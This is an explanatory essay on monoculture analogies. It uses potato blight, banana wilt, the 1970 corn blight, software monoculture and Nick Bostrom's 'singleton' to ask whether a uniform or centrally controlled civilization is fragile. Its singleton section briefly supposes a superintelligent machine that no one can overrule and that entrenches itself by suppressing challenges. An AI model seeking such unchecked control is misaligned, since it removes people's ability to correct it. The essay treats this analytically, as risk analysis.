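# Monoculture Analogies and the Fragility of a Uniform Civilization

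## What is the argument from crop failure to civilization?

Monoculture is growing one crop, or one genetic variety of it, over a large area. It suits farmers because every plant needs the same treatment at the same time, which makes planting and harvesting cheaper. But a disease that kills one plant can also kill similar plants across a wide area, as happened to Ireland's potatoes in the 1840s. Since the 1950s, writers on culture, computer security and the long-term future have applied both the word and this worry to operating systems, ways of life and, most ambitiously, a whole civilization with one set of values and institutions.

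In that ambitious version the argument has four premises:

1. The members of a uniform population share their weaknesses.
2. Where all of them share a weakness, one shock can destroy them all.
3. A civilization under a single controller would be uniform.
4. Nothing outside that civilization would be left to repair the damage.

If all this is right, one error could permanently destroy a uniform civilization but would destroy only part of a divided one.

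Plant disease is relevant to the first two premises, but not to whether one ruler makes everyone alike, which is a political question, or to whether any outsiders would remain. So someone could accept everything plant pathologists know about blight and still reject the conclusion.

### Uniformity, connectedness and control

When applied outside agriculture, "monoculture" tends to cover three properties that can occur separately. One is uniformity, which means that the parts of a system are alike, whatever the cause. For example, if a car model has a faulty airbag, a hundred thousand owners may have cars with the same defect, even though nothing spreads from car to car and nobody directs the owners.

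Connectedness is the degree to which trouble in one part of a system can spread to the others. An overturned truck on a highway stops sports cars, buses and ambulances, no matter how different they are.

Central control is different again, because it involves a single controller, a human or AI decision-maker that no rival can overrule or replace. In a market hall with one landlord and one front door, for example, a fishmonger and a bookseller run dissimilar businesses, but neither can trade if the landlord keeps the door locked.

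That landlord is a single point of failure, meaning a part whose failure brings down the whole system. No individual airbag is one. The airbag case, like a crop epidemic, is a correlated failure, in which several parts fail together because they share a weakness or a cause. Planting more varieties helps against a shared weakness, but adding more kinds of shop to the market hall would leave it just as dependent on the landlord.

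Real disasters often combine uniformity, connection and dependence on a single source. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled more than 8.5 million Windows computers, and airlines canceled nearly 7,000 flights, according to Schneier on Security's *The CrowdStrike Outage and Market-Driven Brittleness* (2024). The machines were alike, a network reached all of them, and one supplier sent out the update. Ethan Zuckerman, in *When monoculture leads to monofailure*, drew the same lesson from the outage as from the potato famine. But The New Republic's *Why the Tech Industry Refuses to Learn From Disastrous Outages* observed that the case "flips the monoculture script a little", because the trouble started with the supplier rather than with an overlooked vulnerability. Dependence on one supplier was therefore at least as much of a problem as the similarity of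 the machines.

### The arithmetic of failing together

Suppose a civilization consists of five regions, and each has a 10% chance of failing in a given century. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five fail in the same century is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001,

or one in 100,000. If instead all five share one weakness, and fail only through that weakness, then they stand or fall together and the chance is simply 10%. The third row below is an in-between case, with a 1% chance of a shock that hits everyone and enough independent risk on top to bring each region back to 10%.

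| | Average number of regions that fail | Chance that at least one fails | Chance that all five fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent failures | 0.5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| One shared weakness | 0.5 | 10% | 10% |
| Mostly independent, 1% shared shock | 0.5 | 39% | 1% |

The first column of numbers shows that diversification, which means spreading a stake over several things that are unlikely to fail together, does not change the average loss. It makes it four times as likely that something fails, but much less likely that everything is lost at once. This is worthwhile only if total loss is worse than the same losses scattered over time. The usual reason for thinking so is that survivors can help the others recover. They serve as a reserve, which is variety outside the main system, such as a seed bank or an independent society, from which people can rebuild what failed.

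The bottom row shows that a shared shock with a probability of only 1% makes total failure a thousand times likelier than it would be if the regions failed independently. Adding a sixth region, or even a sixtieth, hardly reduces the risk, because the shared shock would make the new regions fail too. Investors call this systematic risk, which diversification can't remove because it affects every holding at once.

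### Bostrom's singleton

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the usual term for a single controller, "singleton". *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, and a superintelligent machine too powerful for anyone to thwart would all qualify. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach.

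Bostrom's definition of a singleton covers more than rulers in the ordinary sense. If all sufficiently advanced cultures came to accept fundamentally the same values, he would count them together as one agency, and therefore as a singleton, even with nobody in charge. This treats uniformity as a form of control, which makes the third premise true by definition in that case but leaves it open in the others. It also obscures a practical difference, since people can petition or overthrow a ruler but not a consensus.

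Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form, and that a good one could solve problems that rival powers may be unable to solve among themselves, such as arms races. His main worry is that the singleton might turn out to be bad. States can go bad too, but with a singleton "all the eggs are in one basket," so the whole civilization would go bad with it.

Bostrom then considers what limits the damage when one state among many stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system. Competitors may overtake it, other states may invade or intervene, and some of its people may emigrate. Technology and science may filter in from abroad, and the example of more flourishing societies may inspire reform or revolution. None of these correctives would operate in a bad singleton, he writes, though a good one might keep different societies within itself as a precaution. He adds that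 a singleton might remain stable forever if surveillance and mind control let it suppress every internal challenge. Its values or institutions would then be practically impossible to change, a condition called lock-in.

This case does not depend on uniformity. A singleton that ruled over a thousand dissimilar cultures would still have one agency at the top that could fail and no outsiders to correct it. Bostrom's objection therefore survives even if the third premise fails, but it then rests on the single point of failure and the missing reserve rather than on the potato analogy.

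The correctives also depend on the same connectedness that spreads trouble, because emigrants need a border they can cross and foreign inventions need a way in. Connectedness helps in this way only if neighboring societies differ in the relevant respect. If two hundred separate governments had all adopted the same ruinous economic system, their people would have no flourishing society to imitate and nowhere better to go.

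In *Will World Government Rot?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson writes that global governance becomes "a single point of failure for the globe", which raises the risk of "global suicide" and of an entrenched totalitarian regime. He lists this among the known drawbacks, then adds his own worry that such institutions decay with age. The post also describes how national policies on pandemics, finance, aviation and much else already converge without a world government, plausibly because policy-makers belong to an integrated global elite and are reluctant to stray far from its consensus. If so, considerable uniformity can develop before any central authority exists.

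### How the comparison spread

The cultural version is older than the political one. The anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss wrote *Race and History* for UNESCO in 1952. According to Christopher Johnson's *All Played Out*, it presents cultural diversity as essential to the survival of the species. Three years later, in *Tristes Tropiques*, Lévi-Strauss declared that "Mankind has opted for monoculture" and was producing mass civilization the way farmers mass-produce beetroot. An essay assignment in MIT's *21F 830 Global Culture* (1995) gave students this passage and asked whether he was right. The passage also contains an early form of the reserve idea. Lévi-Strauss wrote that civilization used to be a delicate plant in a few sheltered plots, and that the vigorous wild species around it, however menacing, made it possible to vary and revitalize the cultivated stock.

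UNESCO's *Universal Declaration on Cultural Diversity* (2001), which member states adopted unanimously, states in Article 1 that cultural diversity is "as necessary for humankind as biodiversity is for nature". The article bases this claim on diversity's value as a source of exchange, innovation and creativity, and does not warn of collapse. The Director-General, Koïchiro Matsuura, went further in an accompanying statement, calling diversity a process "guaranteeing the survival of humanity". Neither text explains how a loss of diversity would put survival at risk.

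In a later address for UNESCO's sixtieth anniversary, *Unesco at 60*, Lévi-Strauss (2007) argued that cultures and species diverge under roughly the same conditions: long periods of relative isolation, with only limited exchange. This explains where variety comes from and why closer connection tends to reduce it, but it doesn't show that a uniform culture is in danger. He also gave an example that points the other way, suggesting that uniformity can reverse itself when nothing locks it in. Around 1400, trade and collecting had so blended European painting that one could hardly tell where a picture came from, yet the Flemish and Italian schools, as different as any in Western art, grew out of that sameness.

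Computer security took up the farming comparison most literally. In September 2003 the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body that had campaigned against Microsoft's dominance since the 1990s, published *CyberInsecurity*, a report by seven specialists (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003). Windows then made up 94% of consumer client software sold in the United States. *CyberInsecurity* argued that worms such as Slammer and Nimda had spread quickly because their makers had to guess so little about the next target. It added that spare computers protect against random breakdowns, but not against an attack that can reach them and exploit the same flaw. The only protection, it argued, is a different kind of computer, just as a farmer who grows several crops will not lose them all to the next blight. The report proposed that no operating system should run on more than half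 of the computers in a critical industry or a government.

Daniel Geer, the lead author, lost his job at @Stake, a security firm that had Microsoft as a major client. The NZ Herald credited the firing with bringing the monoculture argument out of academic obscurity. Geer defended the thesis in a public debate the next summer, where he told the audience that he would have to argue by analogy and that his opponent, a lawyer, would do the same (Geer, 2004, *Is an Operating System Monoculture a Threat to Security?*).

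Others objected to the analogy itself. ADTmag's January 2004 column *Questioning the Monoculture Argument* dismissed the reasoning as "rubbish", arguing that "computers are not potatoes" and that software does not wait passively for infection. Schneier, who co-wrote the report, later retreated from part of its argument. His *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010) still held that monoculture is dangerous but found three flaws in the case against it. First, computers with the same operating system differ in their firewalls, settings and updates, which is why the Storm worm infected between 1 and 10 million machines out of more than a billion possible victims, under 1%. Second, running several systems takes money and expertise. Third, a choice of two systems is "little better than one" compared with the hundreds of potato varieties in South America, and each added system gives attackers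 another way into the network.

Variety makes matters worse where the failure of any one part is intolerable, which is the point about extra ways in and the 41% in the table. The remark that two is little better than one looks too pessimistic by the same arithmetic, since two independent systems would cut the chance of total failure from 10% to 1%. But multiplying the probabilities assumes that the systems fail independently, and attackers undermine that assumption. Nimda could spread through any of five separate vulnerabilities, as Geer and colleagues noted, and someone who looks for flaws in both systems can attack them on the same day.

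### What an analogy needs

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the general form of such arguments. A source resembles a target in certain known respects and has some further feature, so the target probably has that feature too, or something like it. Counting resemblances is a poor way to judge such an argument. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same color as", among swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", among line segments. Swans of the same color gather in groups, but it doesn't follow that congruent line segments do.

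Another philosopher, Mary Hesse, required a causal link in the source between the known similarities and the feature at issue, and no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of link could hold in the target. This is too strict as a general rule. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with laboratory electricity. He knew of no causal connection between these properties and the attraction of electricity to metal points, but he still predicted correctly that pointed rods would attract lightning. Paul Bartha requires only a clear connection of some kind in the source and no critical difference in the target that would break it.

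Franklin, though, could put up a rod and see. Nobody can run the trial on a civilization, so the crop argument has to lean on its mechanism far more heavily than he did. In a field the connection is causal, and the argument needs the same chain of causes at every step:

| Step | Potato field | Networked computers | Civilization |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the members share | Genes | Flaws in the same code | Values, institutions or a ruler |
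| What strikes | A pathogen | A worm or a bad update | An error in what they share, or a shock that exploits it |
| How it reaches them all | Wind, water, infected tubers | The network | Command, imitation, trade |
| What is left to rebuild from | Other varieties | Machines of another kind | Independent societies, if any |

The right-hand column is conjecture. It gives enough reason to investigate the danger, which is all that many good analogies in science aim to do, but no basis for estimating a probability. The most likely critical difference between a crop and a civilization is the ability to respond, which is also behind the ADTmag column's complaint about passive hosts. A potato plant cannot change its genes halfway through the season, but administrators can patch their machines, and a society can repeal a ruinous policy if someone inside it is still free to notice the problem and has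 the power to act.

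## What do the potato blight and the loss of the Gros Michel banana show?

Farmers grow potatoes from tubers rather than seed, so each new plant is a clone, a genetic copy of the plant the tuber came from. Plants grown from true potato seed would have new mixes of genes, and most would be worse than the variety the farmer started with. Cloning preserves a variety's good traits, but it also preserves every weakness for as long as people keep planting it.

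Much of the monoculture analogy's force comes from a popular but partly wrong account of Ireland's Great Famine, in which the poor planted a single potato variety, the Lumper, and starved when a disease arrived that it could not resist. The loss of the Gros Michel banana a century later is a much better example of the kind of crop failure the analogy describes, but the banana trade survived it.

### How the Lumper spread

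Between 1750 and 1850 Europe's rural population grew quickly, and more and more families had too little land to live on. The potato was the best crop available to them. According to Vanhaute, Paping and Ó Gráda's *The European subsistence crisis of 1845–1850*, it yielded far more per hectare than other crops, added vitamin C to the diet, and could be grown without a horse on tiny, infertile plots. Until 1845 it had a good record as a staple.

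In *The Lumper Potato and the Famine*, the economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda traces the Lumper to Scotland and dates its arrival in Ireland to the early nineteenth century. Irish farmers were then growing dozens of varieties, and an observer claimed in 1812 that each county had its own favorite. The Lumper spread because it gave bigger crops, tolerated poor soil and seldom failed. Hardly anyone liked eating it. When the English radical William Cobbett visited Waterford in 1834, he heard that laborers got sixpence a day and their board for digging the better Minion and Apple potatoes, but had to dig Lumpers from another field for their own dinner.

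Most historians hold that the cottiers, laborers who rented a small plot of land, gave up security for larger harvests when they switched to the Lumper potato. Ó Gráda thinks this is unfair to them, because farmers first adopted the Lumper for its sturdiness as well as its yield. It was watery, with about 21% dry matter compared with 28% in the Apple variety, but a laborer who ate 10 to 14 pounds of potatoes a day usually got enough calories from it. The Lumper gave poor families some protection against the kinds of bad harvest they knew about, but nobody could have tested it against a disease that had never been in Europe.

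The Lumper was also less dominant than its reputation suggests. A government inquiry into poverty questioned more than 1,500 witnesses in 1835 and 1836. Nearly all named potatoes as the main food, but only 21 also complained about their quality. Nine of those complaints came from Galway and Mayo in the west, and a witness from Tipperary spoke of "Connaught lumpers", as if they belonged to another province. A century later, folklore collectors recorded the names of many other potatoes that people associated with the years before the Famine, including Thistlewhippers, Millers' Thumbs and Derry Bucks. Some of these memories were unreliable, and one potato may have had different names in different counties. Ó Gráda still concludes that the Irish grew more varieties than historians have usually thought.

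Planting several varieties of potato did not protect Irish farmers, because all the commonly planted varieties succumbed to the blight. A farmer with five kinds of potato, none of them resistant, was as vulnerable to the disease as a farmer with one. To escape it, he would have needed a different crop or a resistant potato, which Irish farmers did not commonly grow.

### The same blight in Ireland and Belgium

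*Phytophthora infestans*, the fungus-like organism that causes the blight, appeared in the United States in 1843 and may have come from Mexico or South America. In June 1845 people noticed it near Courtrai in Belgium. Within weeks it had spread to the Netherlands, northern France and the nearest parts of England. It reached eastern Ireland after the middle of August and the rest of the island only after the middle of September. This late arrival probably spared much of that year's Irish crop.

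The table lists each country's reliance on potatoes alongside the loss figures that Vanhaute and colleagues collected. Its last column compares mortality in 1847 with mortality in the years before the blight.

| | Share of arable land under potatoes | Potatoes eaten per person per day | Potato yield lost, 1845 | Potato yield lost, 1846 | Mortality in 1847 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ireland | about 32% | 2.1 kg | about 30% | about 88% | more than tripled |
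| Belgium | 14% | 0.5–0.6 kg | 87% | 43% | up 30% |
| Netherlands | 11% | 0.7 kg | 71% | 56% | up 32% |
| Prussia | 11% | 1.0–1.1 kg | no figure | 47% | up about 40% |

The share of the potato crop that failed did not determine how many people died. Belgium lost 87% of its potatoes in 1845, and parts of Flanders lost 95%, but the great famine did not happen there. Most of continental western Europe got through the 1845 failure fairly easily because potatoes made up a rather small part of the average diet.

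A rough calculation shows how different the two losses were. If meals had shrunk in proportion to the harvest, the average Belgian would have lost about half a kilogram of potatoes a day in 1845, or some 350 kilocalories. The average person in Ireland would have lost about 1.8 kilograms a day in 1846, or nearly 1,400 kilocalories, which is more than half of everything an average Belgian ate. (This ignores trade, and also the seed potatoes and pig feed that had to come out of the same harvest.)

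Flemish farms grew several crops. Vanhaute's *So worthy an example to Ireland* describes holdings of half a hectare to two hectares, with half the land in grain, 15% in potatoes, and most of the rest in clover and flax. These households often kept a cow or two, and many families in the region earned extra money by spinning and weaving linen.

Then in 1846 bad weather destroyed more than half of the rye, the main bread grain, while the potato crop was still far below normal. Belgium's supply of grain and potatoes fell by two-thirds, from the equivalent of 375 liters of grain per person to 125. Mortality peaked after this double failure, not after the earlier loss of 87% of the potatoes. Excess deaths from 1846 to 1848 may have reached 40,000 to 50,000, about 1% of the population. Growing several crops had protected Flemish families when one failed, but not when two failed in the same year.

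The famine killed about a million people in Ireland, or one in eight. Most died of typhus, dysentery and other diseases that follow hunger, and few died directly of starvation.

### Poverty and relief

Ireland's farming was more varied than the diet of its poor. Potatoes grew on only a third of the arable land, and the country sold grain and meat to England. But laborers, who made up two-fifths of the population, ate about 50 percent more potatoes than the average person. When the potatoes failed, they could not afford the other food produced around them.

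Policy also made a difference. Belgium banned food exports in September 1845 and encouraged imports, which covered about a third of the grain shortage. In the worst-hit parts of Flanders, local authorities gave some aid to about two-fifths of the people. The British government kept Ireland's borders open to trade and saw relief partly as a way to transform Irish rural society. In 1847, while the famine continued, it drastically cut smallholders' entitlement to relief. Irish landlords, often absentees, gave little support to local relief and evicted tenants in large numbers.

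Historians disagree about how much a better policy could have achieved. Some regard the denial of food as by far the main cause of the deaths, while others think the shortage was too great for any government of the time to make good. The Scottish Highlands suggest that a crop failure as severe as Ireland's did not have to cause deaths on the same scale. People there ate nearly as many potatoes as the Irish, lost about 80% of the 1846 crop and had the same government in London, but far fewer of them died. The historian Tom Devine, whose work Vanhaute and colleagues summarize, points out that fewer Highlanders were at risk and that they depended less on one crop. They could also find temporary work in the industrial Lowlands, and they received prompt and generous help from landlords and the Free Church of Scotland.

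Ireland got through the famine partly because people could move to places in better condition. Its population fell by about a fifth in four years through death, emigration and fewer births, and by 1855 a quarter of all native Irish men and women lived abroad, most of them in North America. Emigration, one of the correctives that Bostrom thought a bad singleton would lack, saved lives only because the blight had not ruined the countries where the emigrants landed.

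The Irish famine is stronger evidence against depending on one crop than against planting one variety of it. A wider collection of potatoes from the Americas might have included a resistant variety, but no mixture of the varieties already common in Irish fields would have saved the harvest. For a civilization, this suggests that fragility depends on what people could fall back on if their main institutions failed, as well as on how alike those institutions are.

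### Gros Michel and Panama disease

Bananas are a clearer example of a single variety failing. Most edible bananas have three sets of chromosomes instead of two, which makes them seedless and sterile. Growers multiply them by replanting the suckers that sprout from the underground stem, so all plants of a variety are clones, as with potatoes. Sterility also makes it hard for breeders to cross an existing variety with a hardier plant.

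The banana export trade grew up along railroads. Minor Keith, later a founder of the United Fruit Company, began building lines in Costa Rica in 1871 and planted bananas beside them. The plant pathologist Randy Ploetz (2005) writes in *Panama Disease* that by 1905 better transport had turned the banana from a luxury into "the poor man's fruit". The trade relied almost entirely on one variety, Gros Michel, because it bore massive bunches of large, tasty fruit that were tough enough to ship whole. According to the historian John Soluri (2008), in *Consumo de massas, biodiversidade e fitomelhoramento da banana de exportação*, it was practically the only banana on sale in North America for seventy years, and shoppers came to expect its flavor and color in a good banana.

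Panama disease is a wilt caused by a soil fungus that enters through the roots and invades the vessels that carry water up the plant. An Australian report described the disease in 1876, and by 1890 it had appeared in the Gros Michel plantations of Costa Rica and Panama. Researchers group strains of the fungus into races by the varieties they attack, and race 1 attacks Gros Michel.

The blight had ruined potato crops within a season. Panama disease took decades, because banana companies could claim new land once they could no longer successfully replant an infected field with Gros Michel. But *Worse Comes to Worst* (Ordonez, Seidl and colleagues, 2015) explains that healthy-looking suckers could carry the fungus, so workers were planting the disease along with the crop. By the 1950s, most of the best banana soils contained the fungus and uninfected new land was becoming rare.

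Between 1940 and 1960, growers lost 30,000 hectares in the Ulua Valley of Honduras alone. Ploetz puts the damage up to 1960 at about $400 million, or at least $2.3 billion in 2000 dollars, not counting unemployment, abandoned villages or the cost of keeping order.

The industry found its replacement, the Cavendish banana, in collections that nobody had set up for this emergency. British botanical gardens kept Cavendish plants as interesting specimens, and United Fruit had some in its collection in Honduras. Cavendish resisted race 1 and could grow in the infested soils. The companies had to replant their land and, because Cavendish needed much gentler handling than Gros Michel, change how they harvested, packed and shipped the fruit. Ploetz judges that without Cavendish, dependence on Gros Michel would have destroyed the trade. The gardens and the company collection were a reserve in the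 opening section's sense, and they worked because they were outside the plantations but within reach of the people who needed them.

Gros Michel did not die out. *Genetic Diversity of Fusarium oxysporum f. sp. cubense* reports that a search for the wilt in seven provinces of coastal Ecuador found it only in Gros Michel, which farmers there still grow. The export trade lost the variety, but companies kept selling bananas and consumers kept eating them. Plantation workers did worse. Where a local economy depended on export bananas, the disease brought unemployment, displacement and political unrest, and villages could not move to another valley as easily as companies could.

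### Cavendish and tropical race 4

The trade then built another monoculture. Almost all exported bananas are now Cavendish, according to *Fusarium Wilt of Banana, a Recurring Threat to Global Banana Production*, and Cavendish varieties make up about half of the world's bananas. Since the early 1970s, laboratories have been able to multiply plants from tissue, which lets growers fill whole regions with identical bananas faster than they could with suckers.

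Cavendish had grown for decades in soils where race 1 of Panama disease had killed Gros Michel, so the industry assumed it was highly resistant to the disease. It did resist race 1, but in the late 1960s the disease appeared in Cavendish plants in Taiwan, and in the 1990s it wiped out plantations in Indonesia and Malaysia. In 1994 scientists identified the cause as a different strain, now called tropical race 4 (TR4).

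The TR4 strain is itself a clone. Ordonez and colleagues compared the genomes of samples from Jordan, Lebanon, Pakistan and the Philippines and found differences at only about 0.01% of positions. They estimated in 2015 that TR4 might already have affected up to 100,000 hectares.

It has since reached Ecuador, the world's largest exporter of bananas. EPPO's *Fusarium oxysporum f. sp. cubense Tropical race 4 is officially confirmed* (2026), a notice from the plant protection organization for Europe and the Mediterranean, describes a suspected outbreak in September 2025 on a 7-hectare farm in El Oro province. Laboratory tests confirmed the outbreak that December, and the government declared it contained. On July 14, 2026, Ecuador's plant-health agency confirmed a second outbreak on the adjacent property. Its inspectors had found one plant with suspicious symptoms during routine surveillance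 that included drone flights, according to SENASICA's *Monitor Fitosanitario* (2026), a bulletin from Mexico's agricultural health service.

A year after the first alarm, the Ecuadorian newspaper Diario Correo reported that there were still two confirmed outbreaks. The fungus can survive in soil for years and travels on boots, tools and machinery. The agency had trained more than 20,000 people, covered the affected ground with tarpaulins to keep soil in place, and had the access road resurfaced to make vehicles easier to disinfect. Growers feared that heavy El Niño rains would wash contaminated mud into canals and onto farms downstream.

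All these measures reduce connectedness but leave the plantations uniform, since nobody can replace a country's bananas in a season. They may hold the disease back for years, but they have to keep working on every farm and at every border crossing, whereas a resistant variety would protect a field even after the fungus got in.

No such variety was ready when Ordonez and colleagues reviewed the problem. Cavendish mutants from Taiwan had at most partial resistance and did not satisfy the market. Some wild bananas resisted TR4, but breeders or genetic engineers would first have to transfer that resistance to a fruit people wanted to buy. Drawing on a reserve that contains only useful genes takes much longer than drawing on one that contains a plant almost ready for sale, as the reserve did in the 1950s.

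Growing other varieties alongside Cavendish does not guarantee safety either. The first scientific report of TR4 in Bangladesh, published in July 2026, described wilted plants of two local varieties, Chinnichampa and Sabri, as well as Cavendish. As with the Irish potatoes, whether any variety can resist the particular disease matters more than how many varieties a region grows.

### The corn blight of 1970

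American farmers in 1970 were planting many different corn hybrids, so a count of varieties would not have revealed a monoculture, but most of the hybrids shared one inherited trait.

Seed companies had adopted Texas male-sterile cytoplasm to save labor. To make hybrid seed, a company plants two lines of corn side by side and lets one pollinate the other. The seed-bearing plants must not pollinate themselves, so crews used to pull off their tassels by hand. Plants with Texas cytoplasm produce no working pollen, which made this work unnecessary. Corn inherits its cytoplasm, the part of a cell outside the nucleus, only from the seed parent, so every hybrid made this way received the same cytoplasm, whatever genes it had in its nucleus. Companies took up the method widely in the early 1960s, and by 1970 an estimated 85 to 90% of US corn had the trait, according to Marvin Bauer's *The Corn Blight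 Problem*.

Plant scientists in Wisconsin saw the danger shortly before the disaster, while working on another disease. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Yellow Leaf Blight of Corn* (2025) recounts that they noticed in seed fields that the male-sterile plants were badly blighted while the fertile plants beside them were barely affected. They then planted pairs of lines that were genetically identical except for the cytoplasm. The lines with Texas cytoplasm were susceptible and their counterparts were resistant, which left little doubt that the cytoplasm was the source of the weakness.

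Southern corn leaf blight was a minor disease in the United States until 1970, when a new form of its fungus, race T, spread through the southeastern states between late February and June. Moist winds then carried its spores into the Corn Belt, and by late August it had reached Minnesota and Ontario. Farmers harvested about 700 million bushels less than the forecast of 4.8 billion, a shortfall of roughly 15%, though drought caused some of this. The drought also limited the blight in the western Corn Belt, where the air was too dry for the fungus to thrive.

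The United States lost more calories of food than Ireland did in the 1840s, according to the journalist Saima Sidik in *Next pandemic could strike crops not people*. No famine followed. Some farmers lost nearly everything, but about 85% of the national crop survived, and Americans had plenty of other food and the money to buy it.

*Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* calls the epidemic an unlucky result of an advance meant to make seed production more efficient, not the catastrophic mistake by breeders and seed companies that textbooks often describe. Bruns (2017), in *Southern Corn Leaf Blight*, dates the discovery of the new race to 1961, in the Philippines, which was a warning of sorts. But Bauer reports that nobody knew of the weakness when breeders put the trait into their hybrids. The monoculture argument does not depend on anyone having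 been careless. If the breeders were competent but unlucky, competence is a poor safeguard for a system in which nearly every part shares an untested component.

Recovery was quick because the industry still had the older kind of corn. A male-sterile line cannot reproduce by itself, so breeders keep a fertile twin with normal cytoplasm to pollinate it. The seed companies had therefore preserved resistant versions of the failing lines for their own convenience. They went back to making hybrids with normal cytoplasm and pulling off the tassels by hand. *Maternal Inheritance and Maternal Effects*, a teaching page from North Dakota State University, says that this seed performed worse than the earlier material but saved the country from losing its entire hybrid corn harvest.

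Resistant seed was only part of the reason for the good corn harvest of 1971. There was not enough of it for every farmer, and in late August about 55% of the Corn Belt's acreage had slight or mild infection. Bauer considers the weather the most important factor. A warm, dry spring let farmers plant early, so much of the crop was nearly mature before the blight built up, and a cool, dry spell from mid-July to mid-August slowed the fungus. The resistant seed also helped, particularly because states that had suffered badly the year before received a larger share of it. Less than 20% of the acreage had moderate or severe infection, and average yields were the highest on record. The good weather gave the industry an extra year to replace the vulnerable seed.

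### Monocultures without a ruler

No central ruler ordered any of these monocultures, though governments have imposed others. Irish cottiers planted Lumpers because they were poor and the Lumper fed more people from a small, bad plot. Banana companies planted Gros Michel because it traveled well and customers wanted it. Seed companies used Texas cytoplasm because it saved them the wages of detasseling crews. Each choice made sense to the people who made it, and they settled on it without needing a common plan because they faced similar pressures.

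Uniformity developed here without a central authority, as it did in the converging national policies that Hanson described. A planter who grew a different banana in 1920 would have borne the whole extra cost and had trouble finding a buyer, while any benefit to the trade would have come decades later. Someone who wanted to preserve variety would therefore have to make it worthwhile for growers.

Past success made uniform crops look safer than they were. The potato had a good record until 1845, the Texas trait had served seed companies for most of a decade, and Cavendish bananas grew for years in soil full of race 1. These records were good evidence of how the crops would fare against earlier threats, but almost none of how they would fare against a new pathogen. The more successful a variety was, the more land it covered when one arrived.

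The banana trade came closest to central direction. United Fruit owned plantations across several countries, and Ploetz describes coups that replaced elected presidents who opposed it with puppet dictators. It still had competitors, and it could not make shoppers accept any banana it liked. But its size probably helped in abandoning Gros Michel, because a few large companies with research staff, plant collections and capital could replant much of the trade with a new variety. Ireland's cottiers farmed their plots separately, and most had neither another crop to plant nor the money to wait for its harvest.

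## How does variety protect crops, fisheries and investments, and when does it fail to?

Ireland's potato varieties failed together because they shared a weakness, and so did most of the corn hybrids of 1970. Varieties with different weaknesses can protect each other in two separate ways.

Variety protects in two ways. The first is blocking, in which plants that a disease cannot infect stand between those it can, so the disease spreads slowly or dies out. This reduces the total damage. The second is averaging, which helps even when nothing spreads from one part to another. A fishery that draws on many rivers, or an investor with many holdings, has steadier results because a bad year for one river or holding is often an ordinary or good year for another. Averaging mostly spreads the same total damage more evenly over time.

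### How resistant plants stop an outbreak

Suppose that an infected plant in a field of susceptible plants would infect five neighbors. Those five would infect 25 more, and the disease would soon take the field. Now suppose that only one plant in six is susceptible and that the rest are resistant and scattered at random. The infected plant still spreads spores to five neighbors, but on average only

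5 × 1/6 = 0.83

of them can catch the disease. Each round of infections is smaller than the last, so the outbreak dies out. Adding up the rounds (1 + 0.83 + 0.69 and so on) gives an average of six infected plants, however large the field is.

In a field where every plant is susceptible to a disease, an infected plant infects R others. If only a share s of the plants is susceptible, it infects R × s others, and the outbreak generally dies out when that number is below 1. If R is 5, the outbreak dies out when fewer than one plant in five is susceptible. At one in four, each infected plant infects 1.25 others and the disease can keep spreading. For a fungus with an R of 50, the susceptible share has to be below 2%, so a mixture that stops a slow disease may not stop a fast one.

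The calculation makes several assumptions:

- Resistant plants never catch the disease or pass it on.
- The varieties stand intermingled. If the farmer planted all the susceptible plants in one corner, each would have susceptible neighbors and the whole corner could be lost.
- Every infected plant spreads spores to the same number of neighbors, whatever the mixture.
- No spores arrive from other farms. A steady supply would keep starting new outbreaks, though each would stay small.
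- The pathogen does not change. A new strain that could infect only the formerly resistant plants would find five-sixths of the field open to it, and each infected plant would infect about four others.

A farmer can also mix six varieties, each susceptible to a different strain. Each strain can then infect only one plant in six, so the field resists all six strains even though no single plant does. But a strain that can attack two of the varieties can infect one plant in three, and it spreads because 5 × 1/3 is 1.67, which is above 1.

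In models of real mixtures, most of the slowdown in disease comes from the lower density of susceptible plants, according to *Understanding the effect of component proportions on disease control*, a study of cereals. The models also predict more protection when the varieties are more finely mixed. Most of them assume regular planting patterns, equal proportions and resistance that works only against particular strains, and the results can be very different if the resistance is not strain-specific. In the study's own trials with rhynchosporium, a fungal leaf disease, two varieties were enough to reduce the disease substantially, and even very unequal proportions gave much of the benefit.

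Resistant plants can also physically block spores. *Crop Diversification to Control Rust in Faba Bean Caused by Uromyces viciae-fabae* describes a mixture in which the resistant variety, Joya, grew taller and bushier than the susceptible one, Baraca. A controlled experiment confirmed that Joya plants shielded Baraca plants from spores, besides reducing the number of plants that could produce them.

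### The rice mixtures of Yunnan

In Yunnan, in southwestern China, farmers planted mixtures of rice varieties in all the rice fields of five townships in 1998 and ten in 1999, and researchers used plots of single varieties for comparison. *Genetic diversity and disease control in rice* reports that when susceptible varieties were grown among resistant ones, blast, the major disease of rice, was 94% less severe in them and their yields were 89% higher than when they were grown alone. The scale of the trial was important because spores blow between fields, so a farmer who mixes varieties on one small plot still gets spores from the neighbors.

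Both percentages above apply to the susceptible varieties, not to the whole rice harvest. In *Panicle blast and canopy moisture in rice cultivar mixtures*, Zhu, Fang and colleagues (2005) studied fields where farmers sowed a row of susceptible glutinous (sticky) rice after every four rows of a more resistant hybrid. Mixing reduced panicle blast, which attacks the grain-bearing heads, by more than 90% on the glutinous rice but by only 30 to 40% on the hybrid.

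Some of this protection probably came from drier leaves. The glutinous rice was 35 to 40 centimeters taller than the hybrid, so in a mixture its heads stood clear of the plants around them. In pure stands, the air around the heads was saturated at eight in the morning on an average of 20 days per season, compared with about two in mixtures. Dew covered 84% of the glutinous leaf area in pure stands and 36% in mixtures. Blast does better in damp conditions, so planting tall rice among short rice would have helped even if the two had been equally resistant.

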